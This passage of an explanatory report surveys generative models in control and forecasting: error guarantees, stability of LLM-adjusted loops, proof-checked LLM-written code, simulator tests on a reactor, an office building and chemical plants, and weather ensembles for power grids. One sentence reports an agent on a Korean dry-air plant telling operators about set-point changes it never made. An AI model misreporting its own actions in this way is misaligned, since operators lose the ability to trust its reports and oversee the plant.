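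By the same reasoning, 99 past errors can support a guarantee of at most 99%, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so a 90% range could be right on every ordinary day and wrong on every public holiday. If a controller used a 99% range once a minute, the range would be wrong about 14 times a day, and those errors might all come during one emergency.

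Exchangeability is plausible for demand on similar days, but it fails when a factory opens or a heatwave begins. It is also doubtful when an LLM's own commands change the plant, because the new situations may differ systematically from the old ones.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of LLMs in control systems, describes conformal prediction as the most direct route to a probability bound on an LLM's errors. An LLM that plans actions can use it to decide when to defer to a person. If the calibrated set contains only one action, the system proceeds, and if it contains several, a person chooses. However, Du and Chan conclude that no current method provides the uniform bound on LLM errors that a stability proof needs.

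### Stability when an LLM changes the settings

A control loop is stable if disturbances die away instead of growing. An LLM that changes settings could upset a stable loop even if each setting looks reasonable. In the simplest case engineers can rule this out. While the town draws 20 litres a second, the simple controller, updated once a minute, moves the water 12% of the way to the set point each time:

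next level = 0.88 × level + 0.12 × set point

Suppose a range check keeps every set point between 2 and 4 metres, and the level starts in that range. The next level is a weighted average of the current level and the set point, so it also stays in that range. If the valve is fully open or fully closed, the level moves in the same direction but less far, so it still stays in range. This holds even if the LLM sends a random set point every minute. If demand rose to 30 litres a second, the water would settle half a metre below the set point, so the guaranteed range would start at 1.5 metres.

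This proof works because the range check limits the LLM's error, whatever caused it. Du and Chan describe a more general version, in which the LLM's output is the ideal setting plus an error. If the error is bounded and the loop responds to bounded disturbances with bounded deviations, the plant stays within a band that widens with the size of the error and the time between the LLM's decisions. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", because the conditions must be shown to hold for each system.

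Du and Chan also map other features of LLMs onto problems that control engineers already know how to analyse. They treat a slow answer as a delay, a failed call to the model as a lost message, and a setting written in tokens as a rounded number. Hallucination fits less well, because they model it as a bounded disturbance but acknowledge that nobody can yet derive the bound from the model itself, since an LLM can be confident when it is wrong. They report that almost no stability proofs exist for loops that contain an LLM.

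Controller parameters need stricter checks than set points. A wrong set point shifts the level by a limited amount, whereas the effect of a wrong gain grows with the distance from the set point. A range check would have to exclude every gain that makes the loop unstable, which requires an analysis of the plant. Set points can also interact, as in Rosenthal's distillation column, so a separate range for each may not be enough.

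Switching between modes can make a system unstable even when each mode is stable on its own. For example, a system might have two deviations, *a* and *b*. In mode 1, each step sets *a* to twice the old *b*, and *b* to zero. In mode 2, each step sets *b* to twice the old *a*, and *a* to zero. Either mode alone removes both deviations within two steps, so each would pass a test on its own. But if *a* starts at 0 and *b* at 1, and a supervisor alternates between the modes, starting with mode 1, the nonzero deviation grows to 2, 4, 8 and so on.

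Staying in each mode for at least two steps prevents this growth. Alhazmi's limit of one LLM decision every 15 minutes could have a similar effect in a plant that settles within that time. Du and Chan report that researchers have done little analysis of stability across LLM-triggered mode changes.

Du and Chan's survey ranks LLM systems by what engineers can currently prove about them. Guarantees are strongest when the LLM works offline and engineers verify its output before use. When the LLM changes settings above a certified controller, Du and Chan say the system preserves the controller's stability, but the example of the two modes shows that this needs its own proof. When the LLM issues commands itself, they find only weak or experimental support. They don't regard these limits as permanent. An LLM could control the actuator more directly if a fast, certified filter still ensured safety.

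Nosrati and colleagues describe research that instead analyses the LLM itself as a dynamical system and uses control theory to keep its outputs bounded. For the tank, a range check is a much simpler way to bound the output, but an output within bounds can still be wrong.

### Letting the model write the controller

Engineers can also use an LLM to write the control program without running the LLM in the plant. The LLM may take hours and produce many bad drafts, because only a version that passes the checks goes into the controller, where it runs as ordinary fixed code. The LLM's sampling, slow answers and unannounced updates therefore do not affect operation.

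The check can be a formal proof, which the LLM can also write. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that hallucination does little harm here because a proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, rejects any invalid proof, and the LLM tries again. Engineers therefore have to trust the checker, but not the LLM that wrote the proof.

Until recently, formal proofs took experts years to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's LLM, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover the compiled code, which is what a processor runs, so they would also expose any fault introduced during compilation.

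The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned these tests into statements about all inputs and proved the statements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on all inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computer, which is more inputs than testing could ever cover.

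The proofs total about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project. Such a program is probably still smaller than the 20,000 lines of source code that some nuclear engineers consider the limit for formal methods. The main advance is therefore in cost and the number of programs covered, which matters for industrial controllers because many of them are small.

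A proof that code never crashes doesn't show that it controls anything correctly, because the program could still open the tank's inlet valve as the water rose. Engineers would also have to specify the behaviour they want, for example that the program commands the inlet to close whenever the reading is above 4.05 metres. Proving that the water stays below 4.5 metres also requires a model of the tank, the valve and the sensor. A proof about software would not have fixed the stuck gauge or the missing padlock at Buncefield.

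Someone also has to write the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that this work grows with the number of projects if people write a new one for each, and proposes generating specifications automatically for whole classes of task. Fuzz tests make this possible for crashes because "does not crash" means the same thing in every program, whereas what a valve should do differs from plant to plant.

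Researchers are applying the same approach to programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run valves, pumps and conveyors. Du and Chan place LLM4PLC, a system that generates PLC code for verification before use, among the designs with the strongest guarantees. They also describe two later systems, Agents4PLC and Spec2Control, that verify code as part of writing it. Other work they describe extends code generation from text to the diagrams in which many engineers program PLCs. Each guarantee covers only the properties that someone specified and a tool checked.

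Checked code also needs less testing than a live model, because an assessor can count the proof as evidence before the tests begin. Whether a person or an LLM wrote the code doesn't matter, as long as the evidence for it is equally good.

This approach suits tasks that engineers can specify in advance, including most trips and level controllers. It is less useful in the unfamiliar emergencies that make a live LLM attractive, because a program written beforehand contains only the responses that someone thought to ask for.

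## Simulator experiments with language models as controllers

In a simulator, researchers can let a language model control a plant directly without its mistakes hurting anyone. Since 2025, they have tested models this way on simulated reactors, chemical plants and office buildings, and some of the models did better than simple conventional controllers. The best results came from tests in which all the equipment worked. In the reactor test, the model received no feedback on the effect of its command.

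### A language model that moves control rods

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to change the power of a simulated pressurised water reactor. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them further into the core lowers the power. The simulator, KOMODO, has two groups of rods, called banks. The model reads the current and requested power and writes six numbers as text, giving each bank a target position, a start time and a speed.

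The model has 360 million parameters, few enough to train in six hours on one gaming graphics card. The first training phase used only rod commands, without power levels, and the model learned what a valid command looks like. The second phase paired each command with its power change, and the model learned which command to write for a given request. A version that skipped the first phase came within 5% of the requested power in only 0.3% of tests.

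Lee and colleagues trained separate versions on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated examples, then tested each on 2,000 new requests for power changes of up to 50%. They compared the final power with the requested power, using ±5% as the main criterion.

| Training examples | Within ±1% | Within ±5% | Runs more than 10% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 771 |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 89 |
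| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 0 |

The average error fell from 10.05% with the smallest training set to 0.61% with the largest, but the best version still fell outside the ±5% band in 53 of its 2,000 runs. None of those 2,000 runs had an error above 10%, though the true rate of such errors could still be about 1 in 670.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues tested a rule that sets how far the rods move by multiplying the requested power change by a fixed gain. It succeeded in 40.7% of runs. A version with a separate gain for small, medium and large changes in each direction succeeded in 75.8%. It succeeded in every run in four of these six categories and did worst on large power reductions, with 16.9%, because the rods have less effect once they are deep in the core.

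Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these are weak baselines. They plan a comparison with model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly calculates the effects of possible actions and carries out the first step of the best plan. A lookup table would be an even simpler baseline. In the main tests, the starting power and rod positions were always the same, so only the requested power varied. An engineer could simulate a few hundred commands, tabulate the final power for each, and interpolate between them. The table might do as well as the language model, and anyone could inspect it.

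The study shows why researchers need to run a model's commands instead of comparing them with reference answers. When the reference command moved only bank 1, the best version put that bank an average of 27 steps out of 180 away from the reference position. The reactor usually reached the right power anyway, because many different rod movements produce the same power.

### One command, with no correction

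Lee and colleagues call their tests "closed-loop", but the tests use open-loop control in the usual sense of the term. A closed-loop controller measures the effect of its action and corrects it. In these tests, the model writes one command and KOMODO calculates the reactor's whole response, while the model gets no readings along the way. On the water tank, this would be like choosing the valve movements for the next ten minutes and not checking the water level during that time. In the revised version of the study, the researchers explain that by "closed-loop" they mean only that a simulator runs the command and they judge the outcome.

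The lack of feedback makes the test harder in one way, because a controller that could see that the power was 5% off would normally correct it. Some of the 53 misses might therefore not matter in a real control loop. But the test can't show whether a series of corrections would bring the power to a steady level. A model that overcorrects each error could make the power swing further every time. The scoring also ignores how the power reaches its final level, so a run in which it rose too far and came back would count as a success.

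*Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) describes a failure that tests of single commands can't reveal. A neural network, not a language model, learned to control a simulated nuclear plant by imitating an MPC controller. About 15 hours into one run, while the power was rising, a late change of plan called for a rapid decrease. The network then let the axial offset, which measures how unevenly power is spread between the top and bottom of the core, fall below its limit of −5%. Every test of the language model began with the reactor in a settled state, so no request arrived while the reactor was still responding to the previous one.

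The same study also uses its network in a safer way, to propose a sequence of actions that the MPC controller uses as the starting point for its own search. A bad proposal may slow the search or lead to a poorer plan, but the controller still optimises the plan before anything moves.

### Where the reactor model failed

The best version of the model came within ±5% of the requested power on every change of 10% or more, and on 86% of smaller changes. This is a worse result than it sounds, because some of the smaller changes needed no action to count as successes. The score compares the error with the total power, not with the size of the change. If the request is for 104% of the present power and the rods never move, the final power is 3.8% too low, which still counts as a success.

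Nearly all the misses came when the model moved both banks at the same time. It did this in only 75 runs and missed the target in 52 of them. An engineer could remove these misses by rejecting every such command and asking for another, but this would also reject 23 good commands. Cummings wants errors to be predictable in this way. However, the pattern comes from the same 2,000 runs that the rule would be meant to fix, so it would have to appear in new runs too.

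Lee and colleagues see the rarity of such commands as a sign that the model learned to avoid risky strategies. The model moved only one bank in 96% of runs, although only about 60% of its training examples did so. But the version trained on 1,000 examples moved only one bank in 95% of runs, and it failed most of the time whichever banks it moved. The preference appeared before the model had learned a reliable strategy, so it is weak evidence that the model learned to avoid risk.

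Some of the study's figures for the largest errors conflict. It gives the best version's worst error as under 2%, but elsewhere reports that 1% of runs were off by 7.22% or more. The second figure is the plausible one, since 53 runs were off by more than 5%.

Large errors returned when the starting positions changed. In the main tests, bank 1 started fully withdrawn and bank 2 partly inserted. Lee and colleagues trained another version on 100,000 examples, half with this arrangement and half with the two banks' positions swapped, and tested it 2,000 times on each arrangement.

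| Starting position | Within ±1% | Within ±5% | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 67.3% | 99.6% | 10.5% |
| Swapped | 58.4% | 90.3% | 21.2% |

With the positions swapped, about 36 runs ended more than 10% off, even though nothing was broken in these tests. This happened partly because bank 1 has more effect per step and is harder to use for fine adjustments. But the absence of large errors in the main experiment depended partly on always starting from the same place.

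Lee and colleagues also report that their approach transfers to PyRK, a simpler reactor simulator whose commands have only two numbers, with more than 94% of runs within ±1%. They trained the model on 10,000 new examples from PyRK, so the result shows that the training method transfers but not that the skill learned on KOMODO does. In another extension, they varied the time allowed for the change between 60 and 100 seconds, and success within ±5% dropped to 83.4%. The drop may have more to do with the amount of data than with the harder task, because that model had 10,000 training examples and the fixed-time version did about equally well with the same number.

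### What the reactor study leaves untested

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test sensor faults, degraded actuators, hostile inputs or any operation outside normal conditions. They also did not test procedures with several steps, such as starting up a reactor, or reactors that control power by means other than rods. The model's only goal was the final power, whereas real operators also have to watch the axial offset, the temperature margins and the build-up of xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons.

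The model's output also includes no confidence estimates, so an operator couldn't tell a routine command from a guess. Lee and colleagues suggest adding them, along with hard limits on what the model may propose.

They write that the model "would sit inside, not replace" a larger system of formal verification, fault detection, fallback logic and human supervision. For the near future they recommend a still more limited role, in which an operator would ask the model for several possible commands, try them in a simulator and approve one. As an adviser, the model would be useful because it can write dozens of candidates in seconds.

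### A general-purpose model cools an office building

A test on building cooling did include feedback. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model…* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) used GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, to control a simulated air-conditioning system in Tokyo. Every five minutes, the model received the temperature and carbon dioxide (CO₂) level in four office zones as text. It then set seven actuators: a fan, a chilled-water valve, and five dampers, the adjustable flaps that direct air through the ducts. GPT-5 was given a written description of the building but no training on it.

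The simulation covered five working days in summer. The model had to keep the zones between 25 and 27°C and the CO₂ at or below 1,000 parts per million (ppm), using as little electricity as possible. The only check on its output was a program that rejected incomplete answers and trimmed each number to the actuator's range.

Shioda and colleagues compared GPT-5 with conventional rules based on an industry guideline and with a reinforcement-learning controller trained by trial and error over 10,000 simulated days. They also tested gpt-oss-20b, a smaller language model that could run on a building's own computer.

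| Controller | Electricity (kWh) | Time at 25–27°C | Time within CO₂ limit | Highest CO₂ (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional rules | 417 | 90.1% | 97.3% | 1,083 |
| Reinforcement learning | 399 | 97.6% | 99.98% | 1,007 |
| GPT-5 | 388 | 97.4% | 95.0% | 1,033 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 441 | 83.0% | 88.2% | 1,201 |

GPT-5 used 7% less electricity than the rule-based controller and kept the temperature steadier, even though it had no prior exposure to the building. But it let in 8% less outdoor air and let CO₂ exceed the limit more often. The reinforcement-learning controller did better than the rule-based one on all four measures.

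Part of the CO₂ result comes from the wording of the prompt. In early trials the prompt gave only the 1,000 ppm target, and GPT-5 tended to keep the level near 900 ppm. The researchers then added that CO₂ must never exceed 1,050 ppm. In the final tests CO₂ never exceeded this limit, but it was typically about 940 ppm and often went over 1,000. A plant that used such a controller would have to review prompt edits the same way it reviews set point changes.

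The comparison with the rules also depends heavily on one day. Without the last day, GPT-5's total excess of CO₂ over the limit would be larger than the rules' total instead of smaller. That day was cooler and more humid, and the rules overcooled the building, keeping it in the comfort range only 71% of the time, while GPT-5 kept it in range all day. This slightly supports the idea that a general model better handles conditions for which nobody tuned the rules, but the reinforcement-learning controller also kept the building in range all day.

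Shioda and colleagues ran GPT-5 three times with the same prompt, weather and occupancy. Total electricity use stayed between 387 and 389 kWh, but the split between pump and fan varied. The pump used 23 kWh and the fan 47 in one run, compared with 36 and 35 in another. This variation did little harm because the model received the result of each action five minutes later and could adjust.

### Why the smaller model did worse

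The building used more electricity and had worse air quality under the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, than under the conventional rules. Shioda and colleagues tried to improve the model with further training. For each of 30 recorded situations, the model proposed many actions, the simulator ran the rest of the day after each one, and the training made the better actions more likely. After 12,800 responses and 52 hours on a data-centre GPU, the model controlled the building no better than before.

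A separate test by Shioda and colleagues suggests why. They gave each model a situation and two settings of one actuator, and asked it to predict the temperatures and CO₂ levels five minutes later under each setting. GPT-5 correctly predicted which setting would give the higher value in 37% to 98% of cases, depending on the actuator and the quantity. When gpt-oss-20b had to answer without reasoning first, it was correct in at most 2% of cases, mostly because it predicted almost the same values for both settings. With reasoning, it was correct in 42% to 60%.

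At one point after the extra training, gpt-oss-20b cut the outdoor air to the minimum and slowed the fan while one zone was already too warm. Its written reasoning included: "But we don't have dynamic model. We'll assume it's okay." Shioda and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but the prediction test also suggests that the model was guessing at the effects of its actions.

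The smaller model is also easier for a plant to freeze and keep on site. Using a large model over the internet makes the plant dependent on the connection and on a supplier that may change the model, but a small model may control the plant worse than the rules it replaced. Both models date from August 2025, and newer small models may have closed some of this gap.

### Stronger conventional rivals

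*Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) compared language-model controllers with MPC, which neither the reactor study nor the building study included. MPC is often the best conventional choice when engineers have a good model of the plant. The task was to follow a target temperature with a heater and a fan. MPC had the smallest average error. The best language-model controller came close but used the heater and fan more. When the researchers added a penalty for using them, the language model cut back with little loss of accuracy.

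A language model adds little on a task like this, because MPC was more accurate and engineers already know how to analyse it. A language model may be more useful where nobody has an accurate plant model, or where useful information comes as text, such as an operator's note that a pump is noisy. Neither the building test nor the reactor test included such notes.

### How long an answer takes

GPT-5 took 45 seconds on average to choose the building's settings. It answered within 66 seconds 95% of the time, and its slowest reply took 94 seconds. No reply was late, because a decision was due only every 300 seconds. A water tank allows less time for a reply. With the inlet fully open and no demand, the water would rise 47 centimetres during the slowest reply.

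Du and Chan conclude that such delays confine language models to decisions that can take seconds or minutes, with a fast conventional controller underneath. That fits the large general models but not the reactor model, which produces a command in milliseconds. Delay depends on a model's size and the length of its answer, and some generative models are fast enough for much faster control loops.

The smaller building model predicted the effects of its actions far better when it reasoned first, but reasoning slows its response. It produced about 45 tokens a second on a data-centre GPU, so an answer at the 4,000-token limit used in its training would take around 90 seconds. The reactor model avoids this delay because it has learned a single narrow task and doesn't reason in text.

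The system also needs a default action while it waits for an answer, or if none comes. In the arrangement that Du and Chan analyse, the plant keeps the last setting it received. On the tank, this is fairly safe if the setting is a target level, because the simple controller keeps adjusting the valve, but if the setting is a valve position, the valve stays where it is while the level rises or falls. A slow or unreliable connection is therefore a good reason to let a language model change set points but not move the valve itself.

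Du and Chan also describe a way to make fewer calls by consulting the model only when the plant has drifted far enough from its earlier state. This saves money, but the plant is already moving when the call goes out, so the delay comes at a bad time.

### What a checker contributes

Experiments on chemical plants have focused more on checking the model's proposals. *OperAItor* (2026) simulates an acetone plant with eight conventional control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. Language-model agents supervise the control loops, diagnosing faults and choosing corrective actions. With Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the plant stopped 13 times when nothing checked the actions, seven times when fixed rules determined which actions were allowed, and 15 times when a language model judged the actions instead.

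The difference between 13 and 15 may be chance, but the judge didn't help. It may have shared the agents' misunderstandings. The fixed rules helped, but seven stops remained, so an action the rules allow can still be a poor response to the fault.

Other systems simulate each plan the model proposes before carrying it out. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), the simulation includes the fault, the timing of each action and the plant's interlocks, which block dangerous combinations of actions. If the plan breaks a limit, takes too long or moves an actuator too fast, the system returns it to the model with the reason. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* uses a similar cycle of checking and retrying, and reports performance close to that of PID controllers, the standard feedback controllers in industry. When its researchers removed the retries, they found that the cycle was critical for handling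 plants whose response isn't proportional to the action.

These results make it hard to tell how much the language model contributes. If a simulator rejects bad plans until it receives a good one, even a poor source of plans may eventually succeed. A useful comparison would replace the language model with a program that proposes random actions, keeping the same simulator checks and number of attempts. If the random program did nearly as well, the success would be mainly due to the simulator's checks.

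A learned checker can also give accurate estimates overall and still be poor at choosing actions. In the building study, Shioda and colleagues considered using a neural network that estimates how well the rest of the day will go after a given action. Across 470 actions in 30 situations, its estimates had a correlation of 0.9995 with the simulator's results, but its top-rated action was the best one in only 7 of the 30 situations. The high correlation came mostly from differences between situations, such as the time of day, which are irrelevant to the choice of action. A checker that ranks actions therefore needs to be tested on how often it identifies the best action within a single situation.

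### What a working simulation leaves out

A failure in a simulator is strong evidence against a controller. If gpt-oss-20b can't keep four simulated offices comfortable with perfect sensors, there is little reason to trust it with a real building. A success is harder to interpret, because it shows only that the model can do the task when the plant follows the simulator's equations, and a real plant may not follow them.

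In the reactor study, the KOMODO simulator produced both the training examples and the tests. If one of its equations were wrong, the model would learn the error and score well on the tests for reproducing it. The building simulator isn't calibrated to any particular building, and it always produces the same result from the same commands in the same conditions, whereas in a real building dampers stick and sensors drift.

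Checkers have the same problem. When the checker and the test plant use the same equations, the checker predicts the effect of every action exactly, which no checker could do in a real plant. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025), which covers machines that process long sheets of material from one roll to another, partly allows for this. Before a proposed change to the controller reaches the machine, it must stay within the operating limits in simulation, control the process no worse than before, and still work when the simulation is somewhat inaccurate. Researchers could go further by running the checker on one simulator and the plant on another.

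The interface in the reactor and building tests also prevented the models from hallucinating reports of their own actions. The models could send only numerical settings, and the software reported the state of the plant. On the Korean dry-air plant, by contrast, Joo and Kim's agent reported set-point changes that it had never made. Good scores in the reactor and building tests therefore do not show whether a model's reports to an operator would be true.

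Simulators could fill some of these gaps cheaply. Researchers could freeze a temperature reading, delay a damper or reverse a request halfway through, then repeat the run thousands of times. The chemical-plant studies already introduce faults. Testing the reactor model this way would first require giving it sensor readings during the manoeuvre so that it could correct its mistakes.

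## Generative forecasts in weather and grid operations

Weather forecasters can check a generative model against the real world every day, which the simulator researchers couldn't do. A forecast doesn't change the weather, so forecasters can also score a new model on years of past data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental weather service, runs a generative model four times a day. Forecasts from neighbouring days overlap too much to count as independent trials, but each one is tested against the real atmosphere. The evidence for using generative models to forecast is therefore much better than the evidence for letting them control a plant.

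### Why random futures help

Suppose a power company has to decide in the evening which stations to start for the morning peak. With a single demand forecast of 3,800 megawatts (MW), it must guess how much spare capacity to hold. If a generative model instead samples 100 possible outcomes and demand exceeds 4,000 MW in five of them, a capacity of 4,000 MW is enough for the other 95.

The variation between runs that the ISA suppliers object to is the useful part here. Nobody acts on a single sample, so one strange sample usually does little harm. If one of the 100 samples were 1,000 MW too high, the average would rise by only 10 MW. A company that always planned for the highest sample would be more exposed, because one bad sample could make it start several stations unnecessarily.

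Sampling also preserves the relationships between quantities. Suppose demand is unusually high in ten of the 100 futures and wind power is unusually low in ten. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in about one future. But they tend to occur together on still, freezing nights, so they might coincide in eight. Separate ranges for demand and wind would be the same in both cases. Sampled futures can show the difference because each one includes both temperature and wind.

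Weather services used this idea long before generative models existed. They run a physics simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions and call the set of results an ensemble, and each result a member. A generative model can produce the members instead.

### How a model produces an ensemble

*AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) describes how ECMWF's generative weather model, AIFS ENS, produces forecasts. The model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Its neural network compresses that state, adds random noise while processing it, and predicts the state six hours ahead. That prediction becomes the next input, and 60 such steps make a 15-day forecast. A different random seed produces different noise and therefore a different forecast, called an ensemble member. ECMWF runs 51 members, 50 of which also start from slightly altered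 conditions.

The model must learn to turn noise into realistic weather. Earlier AI weather models learned to minimise the squared error of a single forecast, which favours averages. If a storm is equally likely to bring a town 20 millimetres of rain or none, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 10 millimetres, even though that amount won't fall. Models that learn this way produce weather maps that are too smooth and ensemble members that are too alike.

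AIFS ENS learned from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges the whole ensemble. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) gives a formula for it that amounts to:

CRPS = average distance from the members to the outcome − ½ × average distance between members

The second average covers every pair, including each member paired with itself. A lower score is better. With a single forecast, the second term is zero, so the score is the size of the error. The example below compares a single forecast of 0°C with an ensemble of −2, 0 and 2°C on two mornings.

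| Forecast | Score if it is 0°C | Score if it is −3°C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ensemble | 0.44 | 2.11 | 1.28 |

The ensemble scores slightly worse on the morning when the middle forecast is exactly right and much better on the other. Spreading the members further apart doesn't always help. An ensemble of −10, 0 and 10°C would have an average score of 2.72 over the same two mornings.

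Diffusion models also produce weather ensembles, but they need several passes through the network for every six-hour step, while AIFS ENS needs one. Lang and Magnusson report that AIFS ENS also gave more accurate forecasts than diffusion models in tests.

### Whether the spread matches the error

A company can size its reserve from an ensemble only if the ensemble is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. Forecasters often check this with the spread-error ratio, which divides the standard deviation of the members by the typical error of their average. The ratio should be near 1. If the members typically differ from their average by 1°C but the average is typically wrong by 2°C, the ratio is 0.5, and a company that trusted the spread would hold about half the reserve it needed.

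Generative models often fail this check. In *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026), the diffusion version of the regional model HRRRCast has too little spread for many variables, and a version trained on the CRPS is substantially closer to the right amount. *High-Resolution Climate Projections Using Diffusion-Based Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator* (2026) finds too little spread in two diffusion models that add local detail to climate projections. AIFS ENS, by contrast, had too much spread for several variables in the upper atmosphere, probably because ECMWF altered its starting conditions by amounts chosen for the less accurate physics model. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports ratios near 1 for its own model and mostly too much spread for GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model.

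For a power company, too little spread in an ensemble forecast is more dangerous than too much, which only wastes money on reserves. Both errors can often be corrected. *Xaurora* (2026) describes a generative model whose ensemble members were too alike, and a correction that rescaled them according to past errors. The maps looked almost the same afterwards, but the CRPS, a measure of error in probabilistic forecasts, improved by up to 15% for temperature at short range. Like conformal prediction, the correction depends on future errors resembling past ones.

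If the forecast is perfectly calibrated, the outcome comes from the same distribution as the 51 ensemble members. It will then exceed all of them in one forecast out of 52 on average, by the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction. A company that held enough capacity for the highest member would still fall short on about seven mornings a year.

### Results from weather services

ECMWF put its generative ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation on 1 July 2025, alongside its physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, 2025). Lang and Magnusson compared the two over a year of forecasts and found the generative ensemble up to 25% better for conditions in the upper atmosphere. For comparison, *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that a November 2024 upgrade to the physics-based system improved its medium-range scores by several percent, the ensemble's largest gain in upper-air scores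 from a single upgrade since 2011.

The results nearer the ground were more mixed. AIFS ENS was better than the physics ensemble at every range for air temperature, which matters most for electricity demand. It was better for rainfall only in the first half of the forecast, and the physics ensemble remained better for wind speed 10 metres above the ground. Errors in wind speed matter for a grid because, until a turbine reaches full output, its power rises with roughly the cube of the wind speed. A forecast that is 5% too high therefore overstates the power by about 16%. But turbines stand well above 10 metres, so this test doesn't show how good the model is for wind farms. The current version also outputs wind at 100 metres and sunlight at the surface, which are closer to what wind and solar forecasters need.

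Google DeepMind's hurricane model has the strongest operational record. The developer's own account, *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (Google DeepMind, 2026), describes the forecasts as accurate enough to give an extra day of warning. An outside assessment, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026), uses data from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. In the 2026 season up to early September, the model predicted storm tracks better than every other publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It also beat the center's official track forecasts.

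The center's forecasters have used the model since 2025, so they would apparently have predicted tracks more accurately by copying its forecasts. That raises doubts about guidance that treats a human decision as a safeguard. But a seasonal average doesn't show how often forecasters corrected a badly wrong run, and those corrections may matter more for safety.

*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana in October 2026, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle. A check that rejected any forecast far from the others would have rejected the correct one. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) stresses that the DeepMind model's record doesn't extend to its competitors.

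### Grid forecasts and who measured the savings

Grid operators also forecast with machine learning, but much of it isn't generative. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by ERCOT, which manages 90% of Texas's electric load, lists a tool already in use that forecasts the charge in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers. It also warns that the "probabilistic nature" of LLMs limits their reliability in critical applications. That warning is fair for a model that writes instructions, but not for a weather ensemble, which is meant to show probabilities. Verdict reports that Hydro-Québec, the Canadian utility, spent five years on research before it began forecasting demand with neural networks in October 2023, and that it would stop using its old model once staff became confident in the new one.

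Google Cloud (2026) announced that the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper is deploying WeatherNext 2, a generative model that produces hundreds of weather scenarios in under a minute, to improve its demand forecasts. Tami Wilson, the utility's finance chief, said that a one-degree error can change demand by about 100 MW and cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power (Utility Dive, *Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting*, 2026). That works out to up to about $1,000 per megawatt-hour.

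*Resilient, Reliable, Ready* (Smith, 2026) gives a target, not yet a measured result, of saving Santee Cooper up to $3 million a year. Smith works for Google Cloud, which sells the system. At $100,000 an hour, the utility would reach the target by avoiding 30 of its most expensive hours. Smith also told reporters that physics-based forecasts do "a pretty good job looking out 24 to 48 hours". Companies choose most of the next day's power stations within that period, so WeatherNext 2 may bring the largest gains in longer-range planning of fuel purchases and maintenance.

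NextEra Energy, a large American power company, reports savings of more than $20 million so far in 2026 from a tool that schedules power stations and maintenance (Larson, 2026, *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*). Smith describes the product as coordinating generation, fuel, reserves and storage. The figure is therefore evidence about optimised scheduling and doesn't show that generative forecasts saved anything. It also depends on an estimate of what the company would have spent without the tool, and no outsider appears to have checked that estimate.

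NextEra Energy (2025) announced that it would combine generative weather forecasts from WeatherNext 2 with TimesFM 2.5, Google's pretrained time-series model, and with calculations of how power flows through the grid. Such a model learns from many unrelated series of numbers, such as sales and traffic, and then predicts a new series without training on it. This could help a utility forecast demand from a new data centre that has no demand history.

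For ordinary electricity demand, a generative model has to beat forecasts that utilities have refined for decades, and a partnership announcement is not evidence that it does. A fair test would give both methods the same weather forecasts and score them on the same days, including holidays and cold spells. Those days should all fall after the model's training ended, since public demand records may be in its training data. The test would also include a very simple baseline, such as repeating last week's demand, because demand is so regular that even a poor method can look accurate.

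### From a forecast to a power station

A demand forecast affects a power station's output through several calculations. In unit commitment, a program chooses which stations to start, usually the day before, because some take many hours to warm up. In economic dispatch, another program decides every few minutes how much each running station should produce. Gurobi's *Power and Utilities Solution Sheet* notes that grid operators have used mathematical optimisation for both tasks for decades. If the forecast is too low, people and equipment have a chance to catch the error at each stage.

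| Stage | Effect of a forecast that is too low | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast, days ahead | It predicts a mild morning | A physics-based ensemble predicts a cold one |
| Demand forecast, the day before | Expected demand is too low | A second method, or a forecaster who remembers similar mornings |
| Unit commitment, the day before | Too few stations start | A minimum reserve, and a check that the grid could survive losing any one station or line |
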